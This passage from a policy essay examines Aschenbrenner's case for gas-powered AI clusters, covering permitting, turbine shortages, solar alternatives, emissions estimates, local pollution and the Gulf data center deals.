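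Environmental review holds up fewer of these plants than Aschenbrenner implied. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own decisions, so a gas plant on private land, which usually gets its air permit from a state or local agency, may need no NEPA review. The law matters far more for interstate pipelines and for sites on federal land, such as Portsmouth.

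The federal government loosened the rules for environmental reviews under NEPA in 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much a review should cover. The White House also withdrew the government-wide rules for these reviews, and in July the president ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers and their power supply. These changes should shorten some reviews and make lawsuits harder to win.

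The Environmental Protection Agency also relaxed its guidance on New Source Review, which requires a large new source of air pollution to get a permit before construction. The aim was to speed up the building of power plants and factories, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Gov. Shapiro Calls NatGas “Environmentally Sustainable” at AI Conf*. The change applies directly to gas plants, though guidance is easier to reverse than a law.

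Congress has been slower, and a bipartisan deal on permitting was still only a prospect at the end of July 2026, according to Heatmap (2026). Heatmap also describes a bill that would ease permits for gas pipelines and limit states' power over the pipelines under the Clean Water Act, which is the power New York used.

Federal reform can do little about state and local decisions. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, told its critics in September 2025 to fix permitting and siting in their own states, according to Marcellus Drilling News (2025). Most residents at a West Virginia hearing that month opposed two proposed gas plants, and some communities have imposed moratoriums on data centers.

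How much time a reform saves depends on what the developer is waiting for. Suppose a turbine takes four years to arrive and an air permit takes one. The developer can get the permit while waiting for the turbine, so shortening the permit process to six months would not make the plant open earlier. If the developer already had the turbines, the same reform could save six months.

Texas is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument. SemiAnalysis reports that leading developers are planning on-site plants of more than 5 GW there because permits for on-site gas are easier to get. Martos counts 77 GW of gas in development for Texas data centers, about 41% of the national total. Easier permitting clearly influences where companies want to build, but it does not move them up the queue for turbines. It has also drawn many of them away from the Pennsylvania gas fields on which Aschenbrenner based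 his estimate.

Aschenbrenner also saw the climate commitments of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as a barrier to using gas. Two of the three now back multi-gigawatt gas projects in Texas, so this barrier has largely disappeared without any new law.

### Hossenfelder's objection

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a broader case against the schedule in Nautilus soon after the essay appeared. She argued that a company can't produce much more of an advanced product unless its suppliers produce more of every component, and that each step needs materials, approvals and people, who are slow. She thought only someone out of touch with the real world could expect a 100 GW cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

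Her account of the problem has held up well. Developers are short of turbines, engines, transformers and grid connections at once, and relieving one shortage exposes the next. For example, developers rushed to buy reciprocating engines, and Foley & Lardner now lists engines alongside turbines as the scarcest equipment.

She probably overstated the change needed, though, when she wrote that clusters of this size would require "changing the entire world economy". At 30 GW a year, GE Vernova alone could make the turbines for one in a little over three years if it sold to nobody else. Developers have also moved faster than her argument suggests, as xAI did in Memphis. The turbine figures suggest that the 100 GW cluster would be delayed several years beyond 2030, but they give no reason to think a 10 GW cluster is out of reach.

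### Solar with batteries

If turbines are the bottleneck, developers could use another source of power. Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the synthetic fuel company Terraform Industries, argues for solar panels and batteries beside the data center, with no grid connection. Factories already make both in huge numbers, and a solar site needs no turbine or pipeline. Chips cost so much more than power equipment that a developer can afford to install far more panels than it needs on a sunny day. Aschenbrenner cited Handmer in his footnote on solar, but only for a calculation of how much computing an Earth covered in panels could support, which doesn't address whether solar or gas is quicker to build.

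A solar cluster drawing a steady 1 GW would need roughly 4 GW of panels, because panels at a good desert site produce about a quarter of their rated power on average. It would also need about 16 GWh of batteries to cover the 16 hours a day when the panels produce little. At five to seven acres per megawatt, the panels would cover roughly 31 to 44 square miles.

The 100 GW cluster would therefore need 400 GW of panels on an area larger than Delaware. The world installed about 600 GW of panels in 2024, so manufacturing is less of a problem than it is for turbines. Finding enough land in one place would be much harder than making the panels. If developers could spread training over many sites, as Aschenbrenner thought possible, solar would benefit more than gas because land is solar's main difficulty.

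Bad weather is the other difficulty, because sixteen hours of storage can power a data center through the night but not through a cloudy week. By the SemiAnalysis estimate, a one-gigawatt data center that stands idle for a week loses around $200 million in revenue. Storing a week of power would take 168 GWh of batteries per gigawatt, so most designs would keep gas generators as a backup. The developer would still have to buy engines or turbines, but would burn much less gas.

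Developers have chosen gas because it runs at any hour, fits on a small site and, in the form of truck-mounted generators, can start within months. A law passed in July 2025 also pushes them toward gas by phasing out tax credits for new solar farms. But the case for gas has weakened as turbines have become harder to get. A developer who now faces a wait until 2031 for a large turbine could plausibly build a solar site sooner, contrary to Aschenbrenner's judgment that gas is faster.

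## Does the national-security case outweigh the climate cost?

The security case is plausibly strong enough to justify burning gas for a 10 GW cluster, which Aschenbrenner thought would probably be enough for AGI. It is much weaker for a 100 GW cluster, which would emit 290 to 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to a fifth to a third of what the US power sector emits now. The Gulf states would also struggle to power a cluster that large, so the US is less likely to lose it to them than the 10 GW cluster.

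### The security argument

Aschenbrenner made the security case at the end of his chapter, under the heading "The Clusters of Democracy". His reasoning was roughly this:

1. The clusters that companies are now planning may train and run AGI and then superintelligence, which makes them strategic assets. He compared them to the infrastructure of the Manhattan Project.
2. If the United States can't supply power quickly, companies will build the clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies.
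3. Those governments could seize the sites, someone could steal the model weights, or rulers could use the threat of either as leverage.
4. Gas is the fastest way to supply the power at home.
5. Security must therefore come before Gulf money, regulation and "admirable climate commitments".

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner noted that physical access to the machines makes weights easier to extract, and he feared that stolen weights might end up in China. He would have accepted clusters in "close democratic allies", but he didn't ask which allies had power to spare.

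Aschenbrenner compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data center abroad to building and storing the nuclear weapons themselves there. The comparison works less well for theft than for seizure, because a hacker could copy a model's weights over a network, even from a cluster in Pennsylvania, but nobody could copy a warhead that way. Building at home therefore removes the risk that a foreign host seizes the site but not the risk of theft, and Aschenbrenner's next chapter is about security at the AI labs.

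Aschenbrenner also compared reliance on Gulf clusters to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s, when Arab producers cut off exports to the United States. A few Gulf clusters would create that kind of dependence only if American companies had most of their computing there. Gulf hosts also depend on the United States for chips, so a government that seized a cluster could not expect replacements. That might not deter a ruler who believed that one training run would bring a lasting advantage, which is the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind.

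### The emissions he left out

Aschenbrenner gave no figure for emissions. Burning gas releases about 0.181 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so with combined-cycle plants at 55% efficiency the 100 GW cluster would emit:

876 TWh ÷ 0.55 × 0.181 kg per kWh = 288 million tonnes a year

With generators at 33% efficiency, the cluster would emit 480 million tonnes a year. According to Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026), the US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025. The cluster would add between 19% and 32% to that total, and a 10 GW cluster would add 2% to 3%.

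Leaks make this worse, because natural gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. Alvarez and colleagues (2018), writing in *Science*, estimated that 2.3% of US gas production escapes before anyone burns it. Combined-cycle plants for the 100 GW cluster would burn about 101 million tonnes of gas a year. If the gas is treated as pure methane, the leakage would be:

101 million tonnes × 0.023 ÷ 0.977 = 2.4 million tonnes of methane a year

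The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that a tonne of fossil methane causes as much warming as 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 82.5 tonnes over 20 years. The 20-year figure is higher because methane breaks down quickly.

| Million tonnes a year | 55% efficiency | 33% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from burning | 288 | 480 |
| Methane leaked | 2.4 | 4.0 |
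| Total as carbon dioxide, over 100 years | 359 | 599 |
| Total as carbon dioxide, over 20 years | 485 | 808 |

Appalachian gas probably leaks less than the national average. At a 1% leak rate, methane would add only 31 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to the combined-cycle total if its warming is measured over 100 years, or 85 million if measured over 20.

Three Democratic senators have warned that gas can be as bad for the climate as coal if producers don't control methane, according to Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies*. A coal plant emits roughly 1 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. On the figures above, generators would come close to that, at 0.92 kg measured over 20 years, while combined-cycle plants would come to 0.41 kg measured over 100 years. The warning is therefore about right for the quick, inefficient generators many developers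 are now buying, but wrong for an efficient plant with well-maintained pipelines.

### What the planned plants would emit

Several groups have estimated emissions from gas plants that developers plan to build for data centers. WIRED added up the figures for 11 campuses and found that they could emit up to 129 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than Morocco emits, according to Futurism.

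That total comes from air permits, which state a plant's "potential to emit". *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) explains that this figure assumes every source runs at its maximum allowable capacity with the required pollution controls. Real plants usually emit less, partly because developers install spare turbines. A spokesman for Williams, which is building three such plants for Meta, told WIRED that actual emissions could be two-thirds lower, though he has an interest in a low number. Even half the permitted total would exceed Norway's 2024 emissions.

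Bird and colleagues at the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, counted 74 planned plants with 143 GW of capacity. They used permit documents where these existed and their own estimates elsewhere, and put emissions at 662 million tons a year. Day and Chediak, in an analysis for Bloomberg, looked at 99 plants with 126 GW and estimated only 318 million tonnes, enough to raise US power emissions by about 20%.

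The two studies disagree much less than their totals suggest. Bird and colleagues assumed the plants run at full capacity all year and counted in short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tonnes. Day and Chediak, whose figure is lower, assumed 60% of capacity, an industry average. Adjusted for both differences, each study implies about 4.2 million tonnes a year per gigawatt of constant output. At that rate the 100 GW cluster would emit 420 million tonnes a year. This is towards the upper end of the range calculated above because developers are planning so many simple-cycle plants.

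Neither total is a forecast. Cleanview's Michael Thomas expects developers to finish only 20% to 25% of planned gas plants generally. If they finish the same share of these projects, Day and Chediak's 20% rise would be 4% to 5%.

The increase would be much larger in some places. Seven plants planned for Pennsylvania could emit 68 million tons a year, which would raise the state's emissions 24% above their 2022 level, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Amazon's and Microsoft's projects in West Texas could together emit 45 million tonnes, nearly half as much as Washington state, where both companies are based.

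### Air pollution near the plants

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant releases it, but gas plants also emit pollutants that mainly harm people nearby. Bird and colleagues estimate that the 74 plants could release up to 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog and lung damage, and up to 32,684 tons of fine particles, which can trigger heart and asthma attacks. For most plants, these figures leave out the data centers' diesel backup generators.

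The Environmental Integrity Project found in *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers* that about 563,000 people live within three miles of the 67 plants for which it had enough data, and that 40% of them are in low-income households. At least 188 schools are also that close. The group points out that most of the plants would be in counties where life expectancy is already below average. That suggests many of the neighbors are already in poor health, but it doesn't show how much harm the plants would do, which depends on wind, chimney height and pollution controls.

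The senators wrote to eight companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about twelve projects. They asked why the companies had chosen gas, whether they would capture any carbon dioxide and whether they would buy gas from producers with low methane leakage. They wanted answers by March 27, 2026. One project they singled out, GW Ranch in Texas, has a permit to emit 12,000 tons of health-harming pollutants a year as well as over 30 million tons of greenhouse gases.

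Aschenbrenner didn't discuss local pollution. His plan would expose people near the plants to a health risk for the sake of national security, and he proposed weakening the environmental reviews in which some of them could object. Bird and colleagues argue that governments should not rush or abandon reviews "in pursuit of AI supremacy".

### The companies' climate pledges

Before the AI boom, Microsoft pledged to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, Google and Meta set net-zero targets for the same year, and Amazon set one for 2040. By 2025, Microsoft's reported emissions were 23% above their 2020 level, and Google's were 51% above their 2019 level.

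Amazon and Microsoft told Day and Chediak in August 2026 that their climate goals had not changed. A company with a net-zero target can still burn gas if it pays for enough carbon removal or other offsets, so building a gas plant doesn't formally break its pledge. Drew Wilkinson, who organized Microsoft employees to press for tougher climate policies, says the companies are now adding fossil infrastructure "at a breakneck pace". Amazon is looking into solar power and batteries for its West Texas site, which could reduce how much gas it burns there.

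The companies have kept their commitments while backing new gas plants, which makes the 2030 targets very hard to believe.

### Did a lack of American power send clusters to the Gulf?

The best test of this premise is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. President Trump brokered the deal in May 2025, although Washington had restricted technology exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) because of its close ties to China, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The state-backed company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

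The Gulf deals were attractive partly because of power. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that they relieve bottlenecks such as electricity, and Transformer also mentions lighter permitting and easy access to capital. Industrial power in the UAE and Saudi Arabia costs five to six cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the US rate, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. But the lower price would save a 1 GW data center only about $480 million a year, less than it could earn by opening one month sooner.

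Both governments also had reasons unrelated to American power shortages. Gulf rulers want AI as a hedge against declining oil revenue and influence (Soliman, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, 2026). Under the deal that put a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in US data centers in return for American chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

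In July 2026, the US government went further and stopped requiring AI chip licenses for G42 and American companies operating in the UAE, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the exemption covers only specific parties. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the UAE's defense partnership with the United States and its support in the war with Iran. The Commerce Department also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment, Freifeld reported. These reasons did not include a shortage of American electricity.

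These approvals expose a gap in Aschenbrenner's argument. The best AI chips are American designs, so Washington can keep clusters out of the Gulf by refusing export licenses, without burning any extra gas. He could fairly reply that blocking foreign sites without adding power at home would leave the United States with less computing overall. That is a good argument for building more American power plants, but it depends on the goal of staying ahead of China and would be just as strong if Gulf rulers posed no danger.

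The capacity figures don't show an exodus to the Gulf either. The Saudi company Humain plans more than 6 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Abu Dhabi campus brings the planned total to about 11 GW, while developers in the United States are already building 16.9 GW of gas plants to serve data centers directly.

The UAE does not have the "boundless power" that Aschenbrenner said Gulf rulers were offering. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could use as much as a quarter of the power the country now uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A 10 GW cluster in the Gulf is quite conceivable, but a 100 GW cluster would need about five times the power the country uses now, and its builders would face the same worldwide wait for turbines.

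### What the war with Iran did to Gulf data centers

Iran attacked its Gulf neighbors with missiles and drones after the United States and Israel began bombing it in February 2026. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

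Reuters' sources say the UAE now expects to spread most of the campus across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and interceptors to stop drones and missiles. The first phase is going ahead with some added protection, and G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

The attacks support Aschenbrenner's view that clusters are strategic assets, since Iran evidently treated them as targets. They also support his conclusion that the United States should keep the most important clusters at home, though for a reason he didn't give. He worried about what host countries might do, but in this war the UAE helped the United States, and its neighbor Iran did the damage.

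Aschenbrenner's fear about the security of model weights still has expert support. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at the think tank RAND, told Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to secure if companies build abroad. The concern applies to running models as well as training them, because a data center needs a model's weights to run it for customers. The UAE's conduct in the war doesn't show that weights would be secure there, because a loyal ally can still have poor security.

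### Critics of the race

*The AI guys meet national security*, which appeared in the Amerex newsletter about a week after the essay, accuses Aschenbrenner of dismissing climate politics. It complains that he "doesn't even throw anyone a bone" by suggesting that renewables could supply the extra electricity. That is wrong, because Aschenbrenner did name clean alternatives, though only as a fallback. But the critic is right that he dismissed the climate objection without measuring the climate harm he was asking people to accept.

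The same author suspects that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to repair the climate later. Aschenbrenner doesn't say so in his case for gas, and it would be a poor basis for policy because it relies on a speculative repair to offset emissions that are certain.

The Amerex piece also questions the race itself. It asks why a superintelligence as alien and powerful as Aschenbrenner describes would serve one country's interests. It also argues that if people accept that everything depends on beating China, they can dismiss any objection to the industry's plans as disloyal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises a more practical objection, that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage. A cluster using a fifth of US electricity would be impossible to hide, and its power plants and pipelines would be obvious targets.

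Aschenbrenner could answer that if the United States held back, the race would continue and China would get there first. This is persuasive if China would press on regardless, but much less so if the two governments could reach an agreement that each could verify. His case for gas depends on the assumption that China would press on, which he doesn't defend in the passage on power.

### Could gas lower emissions, or serve as a bridge?

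A new data center cluster adds demand for electricity, so its gas plants need not replace any coal plant. This weakens the common defense of gas, that it replaces coal. S&P Global's *Major New US Industry at a Crossroads* calculates that coal emits about 70% more greenhouse gases than the American LNG that would replace it abroad. If the cluster bought gas that would otherwise have replaced coal in Asia, global emissions could rise further.

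A better reply is that a cluster in Abu Dhabi would also burn gas, so moving it to Pennsylvania would add little or nothing to global emissions, and American plants might be cleaner. But this argument applies only to clusters that companies would otherwise have built in the Gulf, currently about 11 GW.

Aschenbrenner could also argue that the benefits are worth the damage. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, a figure that remains contested. On that estimate, the 100 GW cluster's carbon dioxide would do $55 billion to $91 billion of damage a year. That is 5% to 9% of what the cluster could earn at current estimates of revenue per gigawatt, so its owners could pay for the damage and still build. They could also afford efficient turbines, low-leak gas and perhaps carbon capture. Even if security justifies burning the gas,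 that is not a reason for the public to bear the damage instead of the owners.

The last reply is that developers would use gas as a bridge until solar farms or reactors were ready. The emergency Aschenbrenner describes lasts only a few years, while a gas plant can run for 30 or more. Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Floodlight that the building boom risks "locking in fossil fuel for the foreseeable future", and the Center for Biological Diversity warns of decades of dependence. Over 30 years, combined-cycle plants for the 100 GW cluster would emit 8.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If they closed or became backup after five years, they would emit about 1.4 billion. Regulators could write a five-year deadline into the permits, but Aschenbrenner didn't propose any deadline.
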